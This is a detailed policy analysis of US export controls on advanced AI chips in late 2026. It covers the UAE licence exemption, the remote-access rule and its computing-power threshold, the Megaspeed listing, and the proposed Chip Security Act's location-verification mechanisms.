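Part 744 of the EAR, which deals with prohibited users and uses, still applies to the eight companies, except for some missile-related restrictions that the rule lifted for the UAE. BIS warned that being on the list "does not overcome" these controls. Covington says, for example, that sending chips to a restricted-country company still needs a licence. So does sending chips to train an AI model for such a company, if the sender knows or has reason to know that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Part 744 also contains the worldwide limit on renting computing power to restricted-country companies, which BIS introduced in November. Oracle would therefore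 need permission to exceed that limit, even with chips that arrived without a licence.

Morgan Lewis adds that General Prohibition 10 still applies, along with the bans on evasion and on helping someone else commit a violation. The eight companies can't ignore signs that a customer is a front for a Chinese firm. These rules give the companies a reason to check customers but largely let them decide how. A company that doesn't know about a theft of model weights because it never looked for one may not have broken any of these rules.

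Microsoft imported its first UAE chips under licences that reportedly restricted who could enter the site and whose models it could train. Those conditions may have lapsed in July. Section 750.7(i) of the Export Administration Regulations generally releases exporters and foreign consignees from licence conditions once the items can be exported without a licence, though it does not excuse earlier breaches. The provision appears to apply to chips already at a site if Microsoft and all the site's end users are approved entities.

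There are two reasons for caution. The doubt over cloud customers also applies here, because a chip that an unlisted bank uses may not qualify for licence-free treatment. The US government might also have obtained separate promises from Microsoft outside the licences. Neither the government nor Microsoft has said publicly which conditions, if any, still apply, though both could easily do so without revealing anything useful to a thief.

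Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to assess promptly whether they can restructure licensed shipments or pending applications to use a licence exception. This makes commercial sense for exporters, but as they switch to exceptions, BIS has fewer licences to which it can attach terms.

The same reasoning applies to the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that the Commerce Department attached to G42's chips in November 2025. G42 has said it will keep its security system. Morgan Lewis expects the systems that Emirati companies built for earlier authorisations to shape what the US government asks of others. This gives a company that wants its approval renewed an incentive to keep its system, but outsiders can't check whether G42 has done so.

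The May 2025 agreement between the two governments, in which the UAE promised to prevent the diversion of American technology, is still in place. In a press release quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), BIS cites the UAE's commitment to prevent "diversion and misuse" as a reason for its new status. If the UAE broke that commitment, BIS could move it back to its old country groups or shorten the list of exempt companies. But an American company that ran a site carelessly would not itself breach the agreement.

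When a company asks to join the list, the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then tells the company the decision within five days.

Officials consider the applicant's compliance record when they decide, and this is the only part of the rule that makes approval depend on the quality of a commercial company's controls. Applicants do not have to submit a site plan, a customer list or an outside assessment, all of which were part of the abandoned programme for validated data centres. The Defense and Energy Departments sat on that programme's review committee but have no stated role in the new decision. Officials can still ask hard questions, and may well do so, but 30 days is a short time to examine a company with several data centres and a complicated ownership structure.

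An American company's approval does not expire, and the rule does not schedule another review. BIS could amend the list if a company performed badly, but it would first have to learn about the problem, and it receives no regular security reports under the July rule.

### The government's reasons

BIS gave several reasons for the change. The United States had designated the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status it then shared only with India. The UAE had played "a key role" in the war against Iran. It was also the United States' largest trading partner in the Middle East, with investments of over $1 trillion in the country.

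None of this is strong evidence that chips and weights are safe in Abu Dhabi, because a government can be a useful ally in a war and still want a copy of an American model. BIS's description of the UAE as a regional leader in controlling strategic trade is more relevant, as is the presence of an American export control officer there. The UAE does not belong to the multilateral regimes, which counts against it somewhat. But those regimes coordinate lists of controlled goods and do not inspect data centres, so membership would not have shown that the chips and weights were safe either.

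A more practical argument for the exemption is that the government was going to approve these companies anyway. Microsoft had almost run out of computing capacity in the UAE before its 2025 licences arrived. Officials who spend less time on Microsoft can also spend more on unknown companies. This is a good argument against long waits but a less convincing one against security conditions, because BIS could have exempted the eight companies from individual applications and still required a yearly assessment and a chip count.

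### Senator Warren's objections and MGX

In the rule's most contentious sentence, BIS says it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm, for sending semiconductors and servers to the UAE. MGX had used a digital currency called USD1 to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family, issues USD1, and the investment brought the company a great deal of business, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews republished.

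Senator Elizabeth Warren called the rule "corrupt". She said the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, and that Trump had made $263 million in connection with the deal. She also cited reported concerns that sensitive technology could reach China. Warren wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to explain the decision to Congress. Other Senate Democrats joined her in calling for hearings on the investments.

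CNBC noted that the rule contains no evidence that the financial dealings influenced it, though an official document would be unlikely to include such evidence. The Commerce Department publicly justified the rule by citing the defence partnership and the UAE's help in the war. These could be the true reasons, and the timing fits them, but it remains unclear whether the president's income also influenced the rule.

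Morgan Lewis points out that the promise to MGX appears only in the preamble and does not authorise any shipment, so MGX still needs a licence for each one. BIS can therefore require guards, audits or customer checks for MGX's chips, if it is willing to. It no longer has that opportunity with routine shipments to the eight American companies or, until April, to G42.

Warren's concern about diversion to China is reasonable. The government's best reply is that the bans on Chinese users remain in place, but a ban works only if someone detects breaches. The licence exemption leaves more of that detection to the companies that sell the computing power, and a conflict of interest at the top of government makes officials' private assurances harder to trust.

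### The UAE after November 2026

Kessler told Congress on 14 July that the administration no longer intended to replace the Diffusion Rule, according to Morgan Lewis. Repealing the rule alone would have removed the worldwide requirement that the main chip control for the UAE depended on. The November rule avoided this gap because, Holland & Knight reports, it created a new licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE, with an exception for transactions "involving only certain preapproved entities". If BIS takes the word "only" literally, Oracle's bank becomes a bigger problem, but the wording comes from a law firm's summary, and the legal test may be no stricter than before.

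The November rule newly singles out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In those countries, any recipient headquartered in the United States is exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In the UAE, an American company must first be on the list, but the July rule does not require monthly reports. BIS may therefore end up with better records of a small American site in Malaysia than of a very large one in Abu Dhabi.

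Suppliers must now give the warning about restricted-country customers even when a shipment needs no licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A company on the UAE list can therefore hardly claim later that it did not know about the limit.

The 6 April 2027 deadline for G42 and Core42 presumably still stands, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not mention either company in its summary of the November rule. Under the July rule, their approval ends automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. According to the preamble, they will have to apply to keep their status if they fail to "become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define the phrase.

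Registering a holding company in Delaware would be quick and would change very little. Moving G42's headquarters and ultimate ownership to the United States would put more of its managers and records within reach of American courts. Its servers would still be in Abu Dhabi under Emirati law, and Sheikh Tahnoon could remain chairman unless the Americans insisted otherwise.

If the approval expires, G42 will need permission for new chips but will keep those it has already received. The rule does not specify whether the old security conditions would apply again to the chips it keeps. BIS could settle this by making a new approval depend on written security terms for every American chip G42 holds, including those that arrived without a licence.

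## The remote-access rule of November 2026

The companies on the UAE list can import chips without a licence, but since 19 November 2026 they have needed one to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The same requirement applies to data centres everywhere else outside the United States. It comes from *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule, which is a rule that takes effect before the agency takes public comments on it.

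BIS presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* gives an example from Malaysia, where engineers from a Chinese company reportedly brought 80 terabytes of training data to data centres with American chips and trained AI models to take back to China. The chips stayed in Malaysia, so a check on shipments would have found nothing wrong.

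The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". Only the vocabulary seems to have changed, because the rule still identifies the goods it covers by their existing control-list numbers. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

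### The conditions in section 744.24

The limit on renting out computing power is in section 744.24 of the EAR. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, the servers that contain them, or related software and technology if all of the following are true:

1. The goods are going to a data centre outside the United States.
2. The data centre provides, or will provide, computing power to or for restricted-country companies.
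3. That computing power comes to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, at one site or across linked sites.
4. The company knows this or has reason to know it.

No licence exceptions apply unless BIS provides one, and BIS decides applications case by case. It can also notify a company in writing that particular shipments need a licence. Foreign-made goods with only a little American content often fall outside the EAR, but Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that companies cannot rely on this for a foreign-made server containing the chips if anyone in the chain knows that the chips are for a prohibited use.

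National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover sites in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering section 744.24, while the same contract in Frankfurt would need a licence. This is an odd result for a rule about Chinese access to computing power, though American courts and officials at least have authority over the Virginia site.

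### How many chips make 12 million

For the H100, the threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96.

An operator can therefore rent 757 H100s to restricted-country companies without a licence, and the 758th takes it over the limit. Newer chips use up the allowance faster, as these figures from National Law Review show:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
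|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

An operator that rents out whole racks needs the manufacturer's exact figures. At 54,000 TPP per chip, three racks of B300s total 11.7 million TPP, which is within the limit. If the operator used 60,000, a rounder figure for the same generation of chips, the total would be about 13 million, which exceeds it.

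A data centre can rent 757 H100s to a Chinese company whether the site has 2,000 chips or 100,000.

Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s in Frankfurt and another 500 in Amsterdam. Each site provides 500 × 15,832, or about 7.9 million TPP. If the sites have nothing to do with each other, neither operator needs a licence. If they are linked, BIS adds them together:

1,000 × 15,832 = 15.8 million TPP.

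The operator then needs a licence. Data centres are linked if they share resources or workloads "as a unified whole", and a digital connection is enough. Katten lists balancing workloads and replicating data among the signs of a link. Large cloud companies routinely do both, so they should probably count their restricted-country customers across all their foreign sites.

The threshold also seems to apply to all such customers combined. WilmerHale describes it in terms of the access that restricted-country "companies" receive, so two unrelated Chinese firms with 400 H100s each would put an operator over the limit. Katten suggests tracking computing power for each customer group, but this would miss such a case, so it is safer to track the total across all these customers.

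There is a more serious gap if the customer rents from several operators. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, for a total of 7,000, without putting any operator over the threshold. These separate clusters would work well for running finished models but would be much less useful for training one large model, which needs fast connections between the chips. Connecting the clusters might make them count as linked data centres.

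The threshold makes it hard to train a large model at a single site. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 757 of them would take more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations at which the old Diffusion Rule began to control model weights. A company could still do a lot with 757 chips if it only wanted to adapt an existing model or answer customers' questions.

### Companies that benefit indirectly

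The rule can apply even when a restricted-country company is not the data centre's customer. BIS wrote "to or for" such companies, and according to Holland & Knight, "for" covers a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a restricted-country company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one. If a Singapore software firm rents 2,000 H100s to build a model for a Chinese bank, the data centre needs a licence.

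The rule is less clear if the firm builds a model for general use and a Chinese retailer is one of a hundred subscribers, accounting for 1 per cent of the use. If BIS counts everything the Singapore firm rents, the total is 31.7 million TPP and the operator needs a licence. If it counts only the retailer's share, the total is equivalent to 20 chips and nobody has to do anything. It is also unclear whether "providing" a model means handing over the weights, selling access over a network, or both. American AI developers that rent servers abroad have the same problem whenever a Chinese-owned business wants to use their models, so BIS should settle both questions in the final version.

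A Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese group counts as a restricted-country company because its parent is Chinese, but a German carmaker does not become one by employing a Chinese citizen.

Published summaries differ on how many countries the rule restricts. Katten lists 24 destinations besides Macau, including Cambodia, which BIS had removed from Group D:5 in February, while National Law Review counts 22. Compliance departments should therefore take the list from the current regulations.

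### The exception for recommender systems

An operator can exceed the threshold without a licence if it provides the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system". Such a system ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content based on data such as what users have clicked on or bought. A Chinese shopping site could use one to choose which shoes to show a customer in Brazil.

The tool must have no other purpose. The exception excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, or that contains a generative model. The shopping site could lose the exception by using the same system to write descriptions of the shoes. If it ran a chatbot on a separate group of rented chips, the word "only" might prevent the operator from claiming the exception for any of the chips the site rents.

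Anyone who relies on the exception must report to BIS the restricted-country company's name, the aggregate TPP it receives, and the checks carried out. These reports give BIS a useful list of large Chinese customers. But the operator still has to find out what its customer is running, and it may have little evidence besides the customer's word. The customer could also switch a cluster from ranking videos to training a language model from one month to the next.

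BIS also seems to have contradicted itself about recommender systems. Katten notes that the introduction to the rule lets operators that serve these systems continue for 90 days before they need a licence, while the regulation exempts them from the licence requirement. The regulation would normally prevail over the introduction, but Katten advises operators to confirm the exception before they rely on it.

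### When an existing site takes on a Chinese customer

Suppose an American cloud company installs 10,000 H100s in Frankfurt in 2027 for German customers. The company needs no licence for the shipment. Two years later it wants to rent 800 of them to the European arm of a Chinese carmaker, which would bring that customer's total to 12.7 million TPP. Because the change of use counts as a transfer, the company needs a licence before it provides the service.

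The same thing could happen without a new contract. If a Chinese group buys a Dutch customer that already rents 900 of the chips, the operator is then serving a restricted-country company above the threshold. A careful operator would therefore require customers to give notice before they change owners, and reserve the right to suspend them until BIS has decided.

Section 744.23, an older control, poses a different risk to small sites. BIS says it has always applied where a restricted-country company uses more than half of a site's computing power. That test has no 12 million threshold. The table applies both tests to sites with H100s.

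| Chips at the site | Rented to one Chinese company | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | Yes, 12.7 million | No, 8% |
| 1,000 | 700 | No, 11.1 million | Yes, 70% |
| 300 | 200 | No, 3.2 million | Yes, 67% |

Under BIS's interpretation, the supplier of the 300-chip site may have needed a licence all along. BIS advises companies in this position to report themselves, while Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer first. National Law Review mocks the idea that the prohibition had existed since 2023 without companies noticing. The criticism is partly fair, since BIS's earlier advice on cloud services suggested otherwise.

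### What suppliers and operators must be able to show

A chip supplier must now obtain information about the know-your-customer checks done by the data centre it supplies, and be able to give that information to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone located or headquartered in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers. BIS included ownership so that companies could not escape the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

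This is broader than the test for a restricted-country company. Suppose a Chinese investor owns 30 per cent of a Singapore start-up and appoints most of its directors. The start-up is headquartered in Singapore and may have no Chinese parent in the ordinary sense, but the operator has to discover the investor and the supplier has to consider what the investor's control means. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be stretching "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership.

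The rule doesn't specify how much information is "sufficient". Katten recommends that operators do roughly the following:

- screen customers and their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own them
- ask customers to state what they will use the computing power for, including any model training
- ban restricted-country use and resale in the contract, with rights to audit, suspend and terminate
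- keep a running total of restricted-country use across linked sites

The running total is probably the hardest of these for an operator that sells through resellers, because the operator may know that a reseller has taken 3,000 chips without knowing who is using them that day.

A supplier can't protect itself by asking no questions. If the data centre refuses to answer and the supplier ships without resolving the doubt, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. BIS treats a data centre that is "unable" to answer the same way, so an honest operator could lose its supply of chips if local privacy law forbids it to identify customers. The operator might be able to give the supplier a certified total of restricted-country use without names, but it is unclear whether BIS would accept that.

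Suppliers must give a warning with every unlicensed shipment and keep a record of it. According to Legal 500, the warning must tell the recipient that BIS's permission is needed if the use changes, that the recipient must obtain that permission itself, and that it must follow BIS's guidance on customer checks.

The duty applies again each time the chips change hands. If Nvidia sells to a server maker in Taiwan, which sells to a cloud company in Frankfurt, which sells its old servers to a firm in Warsaw, each seller has to warn the next buyer. This gives investigators a chain of documents to follow, but it doesn't stop someone who intends to break the rule.

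Banks may end up enforcing some of this. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that a delayed licence, or a ban on serving an important customer, could reduce the income a data centre needs to repay its debts. It recommends loan terms that keep the lender informed of changes in customers and owners. A bank with several hundred million dollars at stake could well ask for that information more often than BIS does.

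### The deadline of 17 February 2027

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted-country companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence, and applying by then is not enough. BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in December and is still waiting in March. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists this among several questions the rule leaves open.

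BIS has not defined "significant" either. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that the term may reasonably be read as more than 12 million TPP, and WilmerHale takes a similar view.

The legal basis for the deadline is doubtful. Section 744.24 requires a licence for an export, a reexport or a transfer, but an operator that has served the same Chinese customer since 2025 may not be doing any of these, because its chips are already installed and their use has not changed. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the new licence would lift. BIS threatens operators that miss the deadline with "future export restrictions", which it could impose on new shipments without proving that the old service was unlawful. Most operators will want more chips at some point, so the threat should work on them, but it would be weaker against an operator that planned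 to run its existing chips until they wore out.

It is also unclear how readily BIS will grant licences. "Case by case" allows for approval, and Legal 500 takes it to mean that BIS is open to granting them, but BIS has published no criteria for these decisions. An operator has to decide whether to renew a Chinese customer's contract for 2027 before it knows whether it may serve that customer after February. By Dechert's count, comments on the rule close on 19 January, which leaves BIS less than a month to clarify these points before the deadline.

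### Five countries and the American exemption

BIS also introduced a licence requirement for sending advanced chips to, or moving them within, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, regardless of who rents the computing power. BIS considers these countries more likely than others to let chips through to China, and its review of each application takes into account the country's export controls and cooperation on enforcement. Applications for the UAE get a presumption of approval, so a Malaysian company may find it harder to obtain chips than an unlisted Emirati one.

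The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. A draft reported in July 2025 covered only Malaysia and Thailand, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. Later press reports of the plans also named Norway and South Africa, but accounts of the published rule do not mention them (The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in*, 2026).

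No licence is necessary if the ultimate consignee or the end user is headquartered in the United States or has an ultimate parent there. Only one of the two has to qualify, which makes this easier to satisfy than the UAE exemption, which requires the consignee and all the end users to be on a list. An American cloud company can import chips into Malaysia and rent them to a local bank without a licence, whether or not the bank counts as an end user. On its face, the wording would also let a Malaysian company import chips for an American one to use.

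In return, BIS wants a monthly report under section 743.10. The duty falls on the exporter, or on whoever reexports or transfers the chips, although Katten's opening summary puts it on the American recipient. In practice the recipient will have to supply much of the information, and it must file the report itself if it moves the chips on. According to National Law Review, the report covers:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
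- the final destination and any additional end users
- the exact paragraph of the control list that covers the product
- the product's name and stock number, its TPP and the quantity
- the date of the transaction

The report is due by the first business day of the month after the shipment. If an exporter ships 1,000 chips to an American site near Kuala Lumpur on 20 January 2027, its report is due to BIS by Monday 1 February. The first reports, on shipments in November, were due on 1 December, less than two weeks after the rule took effect. The exemption depends on the reports, so an exporter that fails to file one may have made an unlicensed shipment.

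BIS learns from these reports which chips arrived and who received them, but not whether the chips are still there six months later. If someone stole 50 chips from the site near Kuala Lumpur, the monthly reports would not change. The Diffusion Rule's regular counts would have shown whether chips were missing. The reports also leave out the customers who rent the computing power, unless they count as additional end users.

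The exemption resembles a policy that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described to Congress in June 2025, under which allies could buy AI chips if an "approved American data centre operator" ran them. The published version requires no such approval, so any company headquartered in the United States qualifies, whatever its record. Earlier plans reported by the press would also have required American operators to block users in embargoed countries, but the law firms mention no such condition in the final rule.

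Section 744.24 still applies, so the site near Kuala Lumpur would need a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company.

### No standard for guarding the site or the weights

The rule appears to set no standard for physical security, cybersecurity or the protection of model weights. Holland & Knight's list of the rule's main changes includes nothing about guards, locks, encryption, staff vetting or outside assessments. The new duties concern licences, customer checks, warnings, records and reports. BIS also repealed the old control on model weights in the same document.

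The July 2025 draft also lacked security conditions for foreign sites, a gap the Bangkok Post noted at the time in relation to the Middle East. By November 2026, BIS had still not set such conditions in a general rule.

BIS could still make vetted guards and inspections a condition of a licence for a Malaysian company that wants 5,000 chips, while an American company that wants 50,000 for a neighbouring data centre doesn't need a licence. American companies may well have better security on average, but a developer choosing where to put its model weights would want evidence about the particular building.

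The customer checks give model weights some indirect protection. An attacker who rents servers in the same data centre as a frontier model has a better starting point than one outside, and screening may stop some attackers from renting there. The rule also makes it harder for a company from a restricted country to rent a large cluster to exploit a stolen model.

The limit on computing power is a poor substitute for protecting model weights, because a thief could run a stolen model on a cluster small enough to be rented out without a licence. A 1-terabyte model fits in the memory of 16 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. An operator can rent out 757 H100s without a licence, enough for a thief to run 47 copies.

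### Nvidia, Congress and Malaysia

The Tech Portal reports that Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. Nvidia was presumably worried that Chinese companies would buy Chinese chips instead of renting American ones. That could happen over time, though Nvidia also stood to lose sales to data centres that serve Chinese companies. Chinese AI companies seem to have thought the restrictions would matter, because they were trying to secure capacity abroad in the days before the rule was published.

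Controlling remote access has broad support in Congress. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in January 2026. The vote helps BIS politically but may not help it much in court, where an operator could argue that BIS had taken a power that Congress considered but did not grant.

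Malaysia has tightened its own rules. Since July 2025 it has required companies to get a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or ship them through the country. The week before the new American rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their imports of such chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two figures could help regulators spot a site that isn't running all the chips it imported, such as one that has imported 10,000 but uses only enough electricity for 2,000. The comparison would not identify a Chinese customer, because the chips use the same power whoever rents them.

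### Megaspeed

After the rule, BIS took its first action against a cloud company within four days, though it used an older power. On 23 November it added Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, to the Entity List, along with six other firms from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. US authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which the company denies.

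One of the other six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Apex had lent money to Megaspeed through Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which pledged its entire business as security, according to a Financial Times report cited in *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing. A basic customer check could miss a loan like this, even though a lender with a claim on the whole business may have a great deal of influence over it without owning any shares.

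BIS was slow to list Megaspeed. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal no-sell list the next month, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS did not list it for another 17 months. By then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless, and Nvidia reinstated Huang on the day of the listing.

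Republican Senator Pete Ricketts said Commerce still had to explain the delay, and Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell called for a wider investigation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked whether Nvidia had known its client or had sold to "pass-through shell companies". The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that these were the first additions to the Entity List since October 2025, and that the administration had held back more than 100 others to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Operators may reasonably wonder whether BIS will enforce the new limit more vigorously.

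Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to AI chips. BIS had left out a footnote that extends such bans to foreign-made goods, and factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips. BIS replied that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now unlawful, wherever it was made. BIS is probably right, at least about advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a separate provision already covers those chips worldwide, and that BIS deliberately kept it in the November rule. The listing also makes the new licence requirement for Singapore and Malaysia stricter for Megaspeed, because BIS normally denies applications for listed companies instead of weighing each one.

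Neither measure removes the chips that Megaspeed already has. If Megaspeed rents them to Chinese companies above the threshold, it needs a licence by 17 February. BIS's main threat against operators that miss the deadline is to restrict their future supplies, but Megaspeed has already lost those, so BIS would have to rely on fines, criminal charges or the Malaysian authorities to stop it. By early December 2026 there was no public report of a penalty under section 744.24 or of any amendment to it.

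## Chip location checks in Congress and security terms in the American AI Exports Program

The monthly reports under the remote-access rule do not show whether chips stay at the site that received them. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on AI chips after they leave the United States. The Commerce Department runs a programme for selling American AI abroad, and companies that want its backing must include security measures in their offer.

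### What the Chip Security Act would require

The bill dates from May 2025 and has changed several times. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed on 28 June, would add a version of it to the annual defence authorisation act. This version would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a country under a US arms embargo or another country the Secretary names.

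The Secretary could choose among several mechanisms and vary them by region and company:

| Mechanism | What it involves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audit or inventory | Someone periodically counts the chips at the approved site | A dishonest operator can prepare for a scheduled visit |
| Attestation | An American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, certifies that it can account for every chip | The company checks itself |
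| Ping-based location check | The chip answers a trusted server, which times the reply | It gives only a rough location |
| Anything else | Commerce must have "significant confidence" that it would show there was no diversion | Depends on what Commerce accepts |

American operators would probably prefer attestation, since it needs no new technology. To use it, a company would have to keep continuous and "sufficiently secure" control of its chips, including their repair and disposal. At the Gulf site in the earlier example, the local contractor could replace a broken chip only under the cloud company's direct supervision. This control requirement is the closest the bill comes to a rule on guarding a site. The bill does not define "sufficiently secure" or require companies to protect model weights.

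On its face, the requirement would also apply to the eight exempt American companies in the UAE. Oracle might then have to account regularly for new chips in Abu Dhabi, which the July exemption does not require.

The bill would do less about chips already abroad. The mechanism becomes compulsory when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip, so chips that stay in the same hall with the same user seem to fall outside it. Commerce could separately verify who owns such chips and where they are, and keep a record of each chip's location and user. It could also demand information from people involved in a shipment, including those who provide physical security, so a landlord's guards might have to give it information.

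### Who would have to report a missing or altered chip

The original Senate version, on the U.S. Congress website, required the holder of the export licence or other authorisation to report promptly after receiving credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to another user, or showed signs of tampering.

Later drafts left more to Commerce. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which obliged Commerce to include a reporting requirement in its final rule. Under Huizenga's June text, the rule only "may include" one, and Commerce would ask the public who should have to report. If that wording survives, nobody will have this reporting duty until Commerce creates it.

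The June text also changes what triggers a report. Suppose a thief takes 50 chips from a site near Kuala Lumpur and plugs them in across town. Under the original version, the licence holder would have to report them once it had credible information that they had moved. Under the June text, a report could be due when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. If the stolen chips still responded from Malaysia, the check might succeed and nobody would need to report anything. If they stopped responding, a report could be due after a "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. Evidence of tampering, even if unsuccessful, could also trigger a report.

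### Deadlines, staff and exemptions

If the president signed the June text in late December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress by July 2027, draft regulations by September and issue a final rule by December. It would assess stronger mechanisms by the end of 2028 and could take another two years to require them.

Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, considers these deadlines far too long and wants random or short-notice inspections. Such inspections are a good idea because an operator that had sold 100 chips could borrow 100 before a scheduled visit, and an inspector who counted them without checking serial numbers would find nothing missing.

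In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), Congress's budget office (CBO) estimates that the extra work for BIS would take 10 employees and $12 million up to 2031. That work covers writing rules, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress. The estimate does not mention a new team of foreign inspectors, so exporters or outside firms would presumably do most of the counting. CBO expects companies without licences to spend little on supplying information, but it does not estimate what the security mechanisms would cost the industry.

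The June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a device that disables a chip outside an approved area, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Commerce could waive the whole scheme if the scheme put too great a burden on American competitiveness and other conditions were met. To do so, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

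### The defence bill in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence act (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). It is unclear whether the House adopted Huizenga's amendment, but negotiators can add provisions when they combine the two versions.

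They appear to have done so. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the inclusion of the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills on 3 December. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to this. Unnamed people familiar with the talks told Eastland that the bills had undergone "minimal changes", but the final text was not yet public, so the reporting duty and deadlines could still differ from those above.

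Both chambers still had to pass the defence act, as they have every year for half a century, but the chip provisions were less certain to survive. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove another chip bill from the act. Nvidia was in a weaker position this time. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a push by both parties for stricter controls after the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive.

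The Remote Access Security Act was still pending as a separate bill. It would let Commerce require licences for remote access to controlled equipment whose use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). This would give BIS a firmer legal basis for its limit on rented computing power.

The AI Overwatch Act, another of the three bills in the defence package, also has provisions against remote use by Chinese AI companies. Its main purpose is to stop sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The third bill, the Match Act, covers chip-making equipment. As reported, none of these bills would set a standard for guarding a foreign site or the model weights in it.

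### How a timed reply limits a chip's location

A location check by network works roughly like this:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The landmark verifies the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. It converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

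The random number stops anyone from preparing the reply in advance. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

(10 ms ÷ 2) × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km.

The chip, or at least its key, was therefore within 1,000 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is almost 2,000 km away. It could still be in any building in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur.

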